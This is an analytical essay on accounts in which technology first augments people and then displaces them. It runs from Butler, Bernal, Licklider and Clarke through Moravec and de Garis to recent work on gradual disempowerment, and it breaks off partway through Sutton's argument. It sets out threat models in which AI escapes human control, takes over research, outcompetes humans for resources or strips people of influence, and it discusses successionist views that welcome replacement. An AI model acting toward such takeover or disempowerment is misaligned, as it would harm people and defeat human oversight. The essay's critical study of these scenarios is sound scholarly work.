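# Two-stage accounts of technology, from human enhancement to replacement by machines

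## What a two-stage account claims

A two-stage account of technology claims that machines first make people more capable and then make them unnecessary, and that the first stage brings about the second. Writers have held versions of this view since Samuel Butler in the nineteenth century, some with dread and some with enthusiasm. The general term for the second stage is displacement.

A taxi driver with an empty cab has to guess where the next passenger is. *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, by Kyogo Kanazawa and three colleagues in Japan, examined an AI that suggests routes where it predicts high demand. The tool cut the time drivers spent cruising empty. Only the less skilled drivers gained, and the productivity gap between them and the skilled drivers shrank by 14%. The University of Tokyo, where three of the four researchers work, put the less skilled drivers' productivity gain at 7%.

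The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then, the service had opened to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An analysis by the company Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

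Drivers' pay fell after Waymo arrived, but this does not prove that Waymo caused the fall, and nearly half the miles that Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. More importantly, the driverless car did not develop from the demand-predicting app that helped drivers. The example therefore has the order that a two-stage account needs, with help followed by replacement, but not the causal link between the two stages.

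*The Architecture of AI Transformation*, a 2025 work on how firms adopt AI, describes a customer-service chatbot that begins by drafting replies for human agents. As the firm gains confidence, the chatbot starts to answer whole categories of enquiry alone, and eventually the firm may eliminate an entire tier of its service staff. Efficiency justifies every step, and a firm that meant only to help its employees can end up replacing some of them.

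### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People attach machines to human activities because the machines help.
2. The machine part of the combination improves faster than the biological part.
3. Competition rewards whatever performs best, however much or little of it is human.
4. At some point the biological part adds nothing, or gets in the way.
5. The biological part then drops out, or stays and loses its power.

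Almost nobody disputes that people adopt machines because they help. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes such help as the dominant use of AI in firms today, with AI drafting emails, summarising documents and suggesting code while people make the judgements and remain accountable. The paper also says that a firm can be in several stages of adoption at once, which seems true of whole societies too. Machines may have replaced many workers in one occupation before people in another get their first useful tool.

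*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. It also gives reasons to expect machines to improve faster than people. A human expert takes years to train, and nobody can copy the result. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, run it day and night, and update it faster than a person can learn. The paper adds that once people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop paying to learn it, so human skills improve more slowly even before the machines arrive.

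The same work states the premise about competition most plainly. In its account, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, and those who resist the pressure eventually lose their place to those who give in. This assumes that performance decides who survives and that nobody can change the rules of competition.

The human part becomes useless only when the machine alone does at least as well as the machine and person together. If the machine keeps improving faster than the person, it will eventually outperform the person working alone, but that doesn't guarantee it will match the pair. Suppose a machine gets 95 cases in 100 right and a person gets 70. If the person can spot two of the machine's five errors without spoiling any of its correct answers, the pair gets 97, so the person still improves the result. Now suppose that checking limits the pair to 100 cases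 a day when the machine alone could handle 10,000. Where customers pay for volume, the person is now an obstacle, even if they catch errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect this second situation, because they think AI work will become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee closely.

People who stop being useful don't automatically lose their place in society. Pensioners and small children produce little, and most societies look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that those societies still run on human labour. It argues that governments and markets have served people reasonably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. No state has yet been able to do without its people, so there is no clean historical test of this argument.

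### Three meanings of augmentation

Augmentation means raising what a person can do, and writers apply the word to three rather different things.

The mildest form of technological help is an outside tool. Erler and Müller (2025) observe in *AI as IA* that a calculator gives its owner the right answer without making the owner better at arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that raises a person's own functioning above the normal range or adds to it an ability that people do not normally have.

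Gene editing, implants and some uses of brain-computer interfaces can therefore count as enhancement. These interfaces connect the brain to a computer and read signals from the brain or send signals to it. Paralysed patients have used them to control wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought. The line between enhancements and tools is not sharp. According to the extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped to originate, a device becomes part of its owner's mind if the owner always has it to hand and trusts what it provides more or less automatically. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial. If the thesis is true, the phones many people carry already count as enhancements.

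Uploading, or whole brain emulation, goes much further. A computer runs a detailed copy of a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) argue in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a real emulation must reproduce the inner causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The technology is a long way off. As of September 2025, no method could record the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

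Uploading is also hard to place in the first stage, because nothing biological need remain once it is complete. People who believe that the person lives on in the computer will see it as the most complete form of augmentation, while others will think that the person has died and been replaced by a very good copy.

### Two forms of displacement

Displacement can mean marginalisation, in which people survive but lose economic, political or cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. In a harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

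Replacement is the stronger outcome, in which biological humans cease to exist and machines or posthumans take their place. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and whose capacities far exceed theirs. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) warned that the word "posthuman" does not imply that no humans are left. He also doubted that enhanced people would turn on everyone else, noting that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10% today, but don't. This is a decent answer to the fear of a massacre, but a weaker one to the fear of marginalisation, which requires no hostility.

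The vocabulary in this area is confused, and this leads to mistaken arguments. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or most human tasks while people carry on as owners and consumers. On this view, AI replaces workers but does not endanger the species, so evidence for the doctrine is not evidence that humans will go extinct.

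A similar slip is possible with augmentation, as in the argument that brain implants will end up replacing brains because chatbots first helped clerks and then replaced them. A chatbot can answer a customer without a clerk, but an implant that turns a patient's intentions into the movement of a robotic arm does nothing without the patient. The evidence that people become dispensable comes from tools that can work apart from them. It does not apply to devices that depend on a living brain unless someone shows that those devices also come to work without one. A sound version of the argument has to use the same kind of augmentation and the same kind of displacement throughout.

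### Two rival forecasts

A one-stage account also ends in displacement, but it leaves out augmentation, so the people in it need no implants or altered genes. Its central idea is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. In what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, progress accelerates, and people lose control of the resulting superintelligence.

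The outcome then depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. Solving alignment in time removes most of the danger on a one-stage account, but might not on a two-stage account. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states, and argue that these could stop serving people even if each AI system does what its designers intended. The boundary between the two kinds of account is not entirely clear, since Amadori and colleagues also place a gradual handover of control under the extinction doctrine.

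Merger, the other rival, is a lasting union of human and machine in which the human part is supposed to remain, so the first stage never ends. Elon Musk's case for brain-computer interfaces, as Erler and Müller report it, starts from premises that a two-stage theorist would accept, namely that AI keeps improving and will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves radically by merging with it. Erler and Müller find the details of the merger "much less clear". Merger also faces a difficulty in principle, because a merged being still combines a machine part and a biological part. As with the driver and the app, one can ask what the biological part contributes once the machine part has improved a thousandfold.

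Many supporters of merger are transhumanists, who believe that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In Bostrom's version, people are also free to decline. Transhumanism does not settle which forecast is right, and the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, finds both in the movement's writings. Transhumanists argue that humans have always evolved together with their tools, so cyborgs are just the next step, but they also predict a machine intelligence that makes humans obsolete. Scholars sometimes call these two strands carbon-based and silicon-based transhumanism.

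### Forecast and judgement

Whether displacement will happen is a separate question from whether it would be good. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* first asks whether *Homo sapiens* will be the dominant intelligence on Earth in a thousand years or a historical footnote, and judges dominance incredibly unlikely. It then asks whether being a footnote would be bad, and answers that this depends on how the transition goes.

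Successionism is the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas are gradually gaining momentum, and that some successionists explicitly oppose human suffering but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Part of the appeal is the thought that if machines are better at everything, perhaps humans were only ever a transitional stage, and it would be selfish to stand in the way. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) sets out this thought under the heading "The Lure Of Surrender".

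The forecast that machines will replace people is separate from the judgement that this would be good. If machines were better at everything, that would explain why they win, but whether their winning is good depends on further matters, such as whether the machines have experiences and what becomes of the people. It is also a mistake to conclude that replacement won't happen because it would be horrible. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, consider the loss of human influence both a substantial risk and a catastrophe. Someone could also consistently welcome machine successors and doubt that they will ever arrive.

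### Where the critics strike

Successionists can accept all five premises and add a value judgement. The other positions each deny something in particular.

Some AI-safety writers doubt that human enhancement will come first. They argue that superintelligence may arrive while implants are still medical devices, so that machines overtake people who have not been enhanced. They do not deny that machines help people.

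Transhumanists who expect humans to merge with machines deny that biology has to lag behind (premise 2), so they also deny that the human part must become useless (premise 4). If people can rewrite their genes and rewire their brains, the biological side improves as well. David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, distinguishes humans fusing with machines from machines replacing humans.

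*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), criticises the premise about competition. Jedlička objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back, often before a technology has fully arrived. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues' answer is that firms that profit from AI will use their wealth to sway governments and public opinion, and so weaken the resistance. The disagreement is about whether opposition can organise before people have lost the means to make it effective. Jedlička's argument widens the range of possible futures, but some of the added ones contain major social conflict.

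Research on human-machine teams bears on whether the person stops adding value (premise 4), including how long any "cyborg period" of joint superiority might last. Economists examine the final step, since someone whom machines outperform at everything might still earn a wage or live on shares in the firms that own the machines. Philosophers of personal identity question that step for a different reason. If a surgeon could replace a brain one neuron at a time, and the patient woke up each morning as the same person, that person would still exist after the biological part was gone.

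## The first versions, from Samuel Butler to Arthur C. Clarke

### Butler's successors and limbs

The English writer Samuel Butler set out both the forecast that machines will displace people and one of the main objections to it, about two years apart. He spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. His forecast appeared in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in the Christchurch newspaper The Press that he signed "Cellarius".

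Butler starts by observing that machines had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, while animals and plants had hardly changed in the same time. He argues that people keep building the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for animals. Machines therefore improve because they help people. People go on giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect did for humans. The taxi driver's app and the driverless car have no such causal link between them.

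In this letter, Butler predicts that people will survive but be marginalised, and he leaves open whether machines will eventually replace them. People become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines treat them kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This protection lasts only until machines can reproduce by themselves, which Butler thinks people would like nothing better than to help them do.

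Butler's letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. He argues that if this is impossible, people are already slaves to machines. That doesn't follow, because people couldn't give up wheat either, and few would conclude that wheat governs them. Butler has shown that people depend on machines, which makes machines hard to get rid of, but not that machines control people. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, since he also claims in the letter that meat-eating has made farm animals happier.

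Butler returned to England and wrote a reply to the letter, without admitting that he had written the letter himself. *Lucubratio Ebria*, which The Press printed in July 1865, argues that machines are extra limbs rather than creatures in their own right. In its account, an ape learned to carry a stick, and through this habit its descendants came to walk upright over millions of years. They also used the stick as a weapon and a lever, and as their hands found more to handle, their minds grew. Bees, "poorly off for hands", never began this development. On this view, umbrellas and watches are organs. A man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", an idea close to the extended mind thesis, which appeared more than a century later.

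Butler describes no second stage here, so nothing ends the first. He does conclude that enhancement leads to inequality. Someone who can afford a passage to England has, in effect, longer legs than someone who can't, so Butler classes the rich and the poor as different species and calls the Rothschild banking family "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". He adds that a man who commands a thousand horsepower is more highly organised than other people, but not necessarily better.

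The letter and the reply agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a machine counts as part of its owner. The view that machines are limbs fits an umbrella, which does nothing unless somebody holds it, much better than it fits a self-acting machine. Butler's own list of limbs has this problem, because it includes a carriage, two horses and a coachman, who can choose to leave his job.

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes both views in the history of an imaginary country. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", a professor persuades the nation that machines will supplant humanity, and the people destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Another writer answers that machines are only limbs, but loses the argument. The limb view is probably the one that Butler himself took seriously. In a later preface, he traces the novel's discussion of machines partly to a second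 newspaper article, which had treated them "from a different point of view", and says that this view led eventually to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought sound.

### Bernal's mechanised man

The physicist J. D. Bernal began from much the same idea in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). In his account, an ape with a stone and a person in spectacles have both added foreign matter to their bodies, but only on the outside. The decisive step comes when people put foreign matter inside living tissue.

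The motive is Butler's observation that people change their surroundings much faster than evolution changes people, so the body eventually holds them back. Bernal thought the body was already wasteful. He called a civilised worker's limbs "mere parasites" that consume nine-tenths of the energy in the food and also need exercise to prevent disease.

In Bernal's story, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck in an accident and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood, as Bernal says experimenters had already done with a dog, and connect its nerves to instruments and motors. If the result is tolerable, the operation becomes the normal end of an ordinary life. People spend 60 to 120 years in the old body, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making. After surgery and retraining, each of them is a brain in a short, rigid cylinder with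 periscopes, microphones and appendages like a crustacean's. Bernal gave such a being a life of 300 to perhaps 1,000 years, and asked readers to take the account "rather as a fable".

The same surgery could also link minds, because surgeons who can connect a nerve to an electrical circuit can connect it through the circuit to another person's brain. At first people would use the link to think together about shared problems. Later they would leave it open, until several brains worked as one organism with a division of labour and a hierarchy. Old members would pass their memories to the others before dying, so the compound mind would outlive all its original members.

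Manufactured parts then take over memory and reflexes, and eventually replace the brain cells. Bernal writes that even this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". He gives no argument for this claim, though the whole route depends on it. In the end the human inheritance survives, if at all, as "some curious relic", and the new life keeps "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". In this version augmentation turns into replacement without any rival machine, because the people who change themselves gradually stop being human.

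Bernal expected only scientists and technical experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to transform themselves. Everyone else would enjoy peace and plenty and leave the machinery to them. The rulers would use psychology to keep the majority docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". If Earth proved too small for both kinds of human, the modified ones would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the modified humans left for space, Earth might become a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants didn't know anyone was studying them.

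Bernal saw two obstacles to this split. Scientists need a large population to supply workers and talent, and they feel loyal to the rest of humanity. He expected both obstacles to weaken as scientific institutions grew richer and more independent and as education taught people to value science above politics or morals. His argument is weakest on loyalty, which he calls a "terrific force", because he explains only loosely how it would fade. He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" and did not explain why.

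Bernal admitted that he found the bodily changes distasteful to imagine, and thought each side should accept that the other might be right. He also expected the surgery to have unpredictable mental effects, which might "wreck the whole organism", but he regarded this sort of daring as "the essential quality of life". In a foreword dated November 1968, he wrote that the book still seemed valid to him, although the closing chapters, which contain the human zoo and the even chance, needed the most alteration.

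The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Bernal's central argument "balderdash" in *new man*, a short note signed CRS. Bernal himself had raised the possibility that responsive machines outside the body could give people all the control they need. Shalizi takes this as a concession, arguing that if ordinary people can work the same mechanisms, they have no reason to give up their bodies. Shalizi also sees no obvious gain in thinking, since the person in the cylinder has the same brain. Thinking may well get worse, because the brain evolved together with the body and, as anyone who has had a fever knows, upsetting one upsets the other. Shalizi adds that if tools already belong to the species, as Bernal says, then the tools can evolve while the body stays as it is.

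This objection is strong against the cylinder but weaker against the wiring. Bernal thought that people would have to control more machinery than two hands and two feet could manage, which is a reason to connect nerves directly to motors. A group of linked minds might also think better than its members, even if every brain in it were unchanged. Neither kind of connection requires anyone to lose their body, so what is left of Bernal's argument supports only implants.

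Shalizi's alternative has a difficulty too. If the tools alone evolve, they might go on evolving until they no longer need a user, which is what Butler feared in 1863. Bernal hardly considered this possibility. The artificial life he imagined stays "ancillary to human activity", and people don't let it evolve freely except in experiments.

### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to think together in real time. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where one example is the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food. Licklider also mentions in passing a computer program that could already prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes.

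A tool that only extends the arm or the eye is not a partner in this sense, and neither are the large control systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The people who remained in those systems did the jobs that no machine could yet do, and were "there more to help than to be helped". Butler had predicted that people would end up tending machines, and Licklider reports that this was already happening in a few places.

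The case for partnership rests on a small study Licklider made of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured speech and noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the study makes it plausible that a computer could free a researcher to spend more time thinking.

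In Licklider's account, people would choose the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work between decisions. He expected this division of work to hold "at least in the early years". He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, and that the partnership would fill the time until then.

Licklider also estimated how long that period would last. A study group working for the Air Force had predicted that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it. He added that the 15 might be 10 or 500, but he expected those years to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

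Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is so wide that it is barely a forecast, and more than six decades later it still isn't wrong. He based it on signs of rapid progress such as the General Problem Solver, a program he thought might free machines from their narrow specialities. In *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says these signs proved misleading. Karpathy finds more lasting value in the structure of the argument, which is that augmentation may be only a phase on the way to full automation but still last long enough to be worth planning for.

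Licklider gives very little argument for the second stage. He concedes the distant future to machines partly to avoid a quarrel with other AI enthusiasts. He doesn't say what people would do once the machines no longer needed them, or whether he would regret it.

### Clarke's question about stability

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did not regret the prospect of machines replacing humans. In "The Obsolescence of Man", first published in *Playboy* in July 1961 and included the next year in his *Profiles of the Future*, he wrote that it was more accurate to say "tools invented Man" than that man invented tools. He explained this at greater length in *Tomorrow's Explorers* (2003). In his account, tool use favored apes that walked upright and had clever hands, so the first tool users "doomed themselves" by bringing about the new species that made them obsolete. Clarke thought that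 humans might be repeating the process with their machines.

This is the same example as the ape with the stick in Butler's 1865 article, but used to support the opposite conclusion. The prehistory fits Butler's version better, because the ape-men were replaced by their own descendants, changed by a long history of using tools, and not by the tools themselves. That might be a model for Bernal's altered humans, but it is a poor one for a space probe, which is not descended from anyone in that sense.

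Clarke had other reasons to expect machines to replace people. In the 1961 essay, he pointed out that even a machine less intelligent than its makers might escape their control by working too fast for them. In 2003, he added that people can live unprotected in only a tiny part of the universe, while machines tolerate extreme temperatures and can wait centuries to reach a destination. The argument from space is a good reason to think machines would do better at travelling to the stars, but it doesn't explain why they would displace anyone on Earth.

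Before any of that, Clarke imagined people joining "temporary unions" with machines, becoming a submarine or a television network for a while. "The Obsolescence of Man" also raises a question that anyone who expects merger has to answer: whether a union of human and machine can be stable. Clarke's later writing mostly suggests that it can't. In passages from the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) that Smithsonian Magazine quotes in *Inching Closer to Clarke’s Prediction*, an alien species moves into metal and plastic "as soon as their machines were better than their bodies", transferring first their brains and later only their thoughts. In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, Clarke suggested that intelligence can arise only from living things but may then learn to do without them. If that is right, the union lasts until the machine part can support a mind by itself. Like Bernal, Clarke assumes that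 a mind can be transferred to a machine.

In the front matter of *Profiles of the Future*, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*, Clarke describes the book as an inquiry into what is possible, as opposed to what is probable or desirable. He doesn't present it as a forecast, and says he is concerned "with what, not with when".

Clarke was much less guarded in *The Mind of the Machine*, which Playboy published in 1968. He expected machines to start improving themselves soon after they became intelligent, with each generation lasting perhaps a few months. The idea owed a good deal to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need make. Clarke thought that well before the late twenty-first century, even a superior person's talents would be as hard to sell as muscle power. Augmentation plays almost no part in this account, so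 it is closer to a one-stage forecast. The writer Vernor Vinge later argued that ultraintelligent machines might arrive before people had enhanced themselves.

Clarke then asks, "In an automated world run by machines, what is the optimum human population?" He says zero is a possible answer, but he also works out a larger one from a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had told him there was no point in a world with more people than one person could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke puts that number between 10,000 and 100,000. After a generous allowance for duplication, wastage and special talents, he arrives at a million, at a time when the actual population had already passed three billion.

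Clarke bases his calculation on how many people someone can get to know, which has no obvious bearing on how many people there should be. He also never says who the optimum is for. This matters because machines that had no use for people might choose zero, while the people already alive would presumably want a number that included them.

In the same essay, Clarke asks whether people and machines could coexist without any bodily union. He sees no reason why this shouldn't be stable, "at least for many centuries", and compares such people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of the technology around them and prosper. But the Amish are citizens, and the law protects their farms. Clarke doesn't say what would protect a small human population from machines that wanted its land, except that there would be "no areas of conflict".

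Clarke clearly liked the prospect. He imagined people living as nomads in a world that had mostly gone back to wilderness, with games and education to keep them from boredom, while the machines might eventually leave for the galaxy. He suggested that humanity's role may be to create God, after which "It will be time to play." The roboticist Hans Moravec later developed this view into a fuller case for machine successors.

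### What the four argued and what they asserted

| Account | What drives the first stage | What ends it | What becomes of people | The author's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | People keep building machines that serve them | Machines become self-acting | They live like well-kept domestic animals | Calls for war on machines, perhaps as satire |
| Butler, 1865 | People add tools to their bodies as limbs | Nothing | They advance, the rich far more than the poor | Favourable |
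| Bernal, 1929 | People outgrow what their bodies can do | Manufactured parts replace the last living ones | A minority becomes a new species and the rest fall behind | Fascinated, with some distaste |
| Licklider, 1960 | Computers take over the clerical part of thinking | Machines outdo the brain in most functions | Left unsaid | Enthusiastic about the interim |
| Clarke, 1961–68 | Tools shape their users, and later machines may join with them | Machines improve themselves | A small population lives at leisure | Welcoming |

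The best-supported claim in these accounts is that machines change faster than bodies do. Butler and Bernal both argue for it from the history of tools, and the record since then supports them. Butler also argues that people select machines for their usefulness, which explains why they would keep improving machines that might displace them.

These early accounts offer much less evidence for the claim that the human part will become useless. Licklider concedes the claim, and Clarke infers it from the machines' speed and intelligence. Neither asks whether a person working with the better machine might still do better than the machine alone. Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on competition, which has only a small part in these early accounts. Bernal brings it in when he says that the better-organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense",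 but he never explains how a docile and contented majority would threaten them.

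## The case for welcoming machine successors

Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave a timescale for the prospect that Clarke had sketched. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would become as complex as people within a century and then surpass them. He thought people should feel about this roughly as parents do when their children outdo them. Most later successionists repeat some part of his case.

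### Four generations of robots

By the 1960s computers could prove theorems and play good checkers, but when researchers gave them cameras and arms, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) attributes this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so they are superb at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly without noticing, because until recently they had no competition. He concludes that perception and movement are the hard part, and that robots will acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did.

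He then estimated how much computing this would take. He calculated that a robot needed about a billion calculations a second to match the human retina, and scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected good enough hardware in less than fifty years. He divided that period into four generations and measured their power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) repeats the scheme with one figure changed.

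| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Gets around and handles everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (1993) or 30,000,000 (1994) | Human | Reasons and understands language |

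Suppose a robot is cooking in a kitchen that is too cramped for one of the steps. A first-generation robot gets stuck, and its owner has to clear some space or find new software. A second-generation robot finds its own solution after a few failed attempts. A third-generation robot practises in simulation and probably succeeds at the first attempt. A fourth-generation robot can take an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and at that point the machines begin to design their successors.

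The 1994 figure for the last generation is more believable. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, 1,000 MIPS in 2000 becomes about 30 million in 2030. The other figure, three million, would fall short of Moravec's own estimate for the brain.

Computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, ten trillion operations a second, earlier than he predicted. Consumer graphics cards passed it in about 2017, but nothing that ran on them had the general abilities of a person. Either his estimate was too low or the software was much harder than he thought. He also expected general-purpose robots in factories, and then in some homes, before 2010, but they are still not a common household appliance. Waymo's cars see and move well, but they do only one job.

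He also got the order wrong. He thought conventional AI had dealt with "about one millionth of the problem" and that robotics would make the fastest progress on the rest. Instead, programs that learned mostly from text could hold a conversation and write software years before the 2030s, while robots remained clumsy. This fits his observation that reasoning is easier than perception, but not his timetable. The period he predicted for his fourth generation hasn't begun, so the final date could still be about right.

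### Retirement on Earth and competition in space

In Moravec's forecast, robots take over so much work that people live on taxes paid by automated companies. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". People keep the vote and use it to protect their pensions. They also write the law into the companies' software, so that the companies don't want to cheat. The companies build detailed models of human psychology to sell things, and they steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers".

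Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal standing as a human, their income, their vote and the right to live on Earth, and would receive a severance payment to start a home in space. He calls these emigrants "Exes", a term he also uses for robot companies whose parent firms have failed.

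Unlike any animal, the Exes continually redesign themselves, so they might suddenly adopt silicon neurons. In space, an Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten and its materials reused, and Moravec says this may be routine for people who "dally too long on slow Earth". A few might escape past the others, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. On this account, people can't compete with the last generation because they learn slowly and evolve even more slowly, while their rivals can rebuild themselves at will.

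It is hard to see what keeps the retirement safe. The laws inside the orphaned companies weaken as the companies alter themselves without human voters to direct them. Moravec proposes that law-abiding companies defend the planet, and he expects most Exes to stay decent because a bad reputation does great harm in a community of immortals. But a reputation for decency matters most among those who have something to trade. Retired humans would have little to offer an Ex the size of a planet, and other Exes might not think worse of it for cheating humans.

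Moravec calls the machines children because they would inherit people's knowledge and culture, although not their genes. In 1993 he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor", or else "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view. He didn't mind which description was right, partly because he thought a person could survive the replacement of every part of the body and brain. But he also had "few qualms" about keeping superior thinking machines in bondage and without a vote, because he thought engineers could build them to enjoy it. Few parents would say that of a child, so Moravec seems to regard the machines as property while people need their labour and as family once they take over.

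### The genetic takeover

*Mind Children* borrows its main analogy from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay. In his theory, tiny clay crystals copied their own patterns of defects as they grew. Some began to use carbon compounds, which helped the crystals copy themselves. The carbon compounds gradually took on more of this work, until one kind could copy itself without the clay. DNA and all living things descend from that compound, and the crystals no longer played a part. Cairns-Smith called this a "genetic takeover".

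Moravec thought a second takeover had begun, in which our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", a line quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In his account, genes built brains because brains helped genes to spread. Brains then began to pass on information of their own, as language, science and technology. This inheritance changes far faster than DNA, and it will need human beings to carry it only until machines can maintain and improve themselves.

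As in Butler's 1863 letter, the first stage brings about the second, because the second replicator develops inside the first and spreads by being useful to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk used a similar image. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

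The analogy is weak evidence. Cairns-Smith's theory is one speculation among many about the origin of life, so the first takeover may never have happened. People, unlike clay, can also see a takeover coming and do something about it. Even if the theory is right, it gives no reason to welcome the next takeover. DNA did not deserve to replace clay, and the replacement did not harm the clay, because crystals have no lives that can go well or badly.

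### De Garis's war

Moravec expected voters to manage the change by sending the most ambitious people into space. Hugo de Garis, who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, thought people would fight over it. *The Artilect War* (2005) uses "artilects" for artificial intellects that might be trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person. De Garis predicted that the dispute over whether to build them would dominate twenty-first-century politics. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty, while "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists because nobody could be sure that artilects would tolerate humans any more than humans tolerate mosquitoes. A third group would want to turn themselves into artilects, which would frighten the Terrans just as much.

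The Terrans have a reason to strike first, because once artilects exist it is too late to oppose them. The Cosmists can foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the war late in the century, with weapons that could kill billions of people. He based that figure partly on extrapolating the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon, which is a poor method, since no war after 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War. The reasoning about a first strike doesn't depend on the figure, and it applies to any technology that one side regards as fatal and irreversible.

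De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with many misgivings. He thought their project might lead to billions of deaths before any machine attacked people, but he still couldn't bring himself to oppose it. He valued godlike minds so highly that human losses hardly counted in comparison. This way of adding up value would justify almost any sacrifice, which is a good reason to distrust it.

### Sutton's four steps

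Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September of that year:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
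3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

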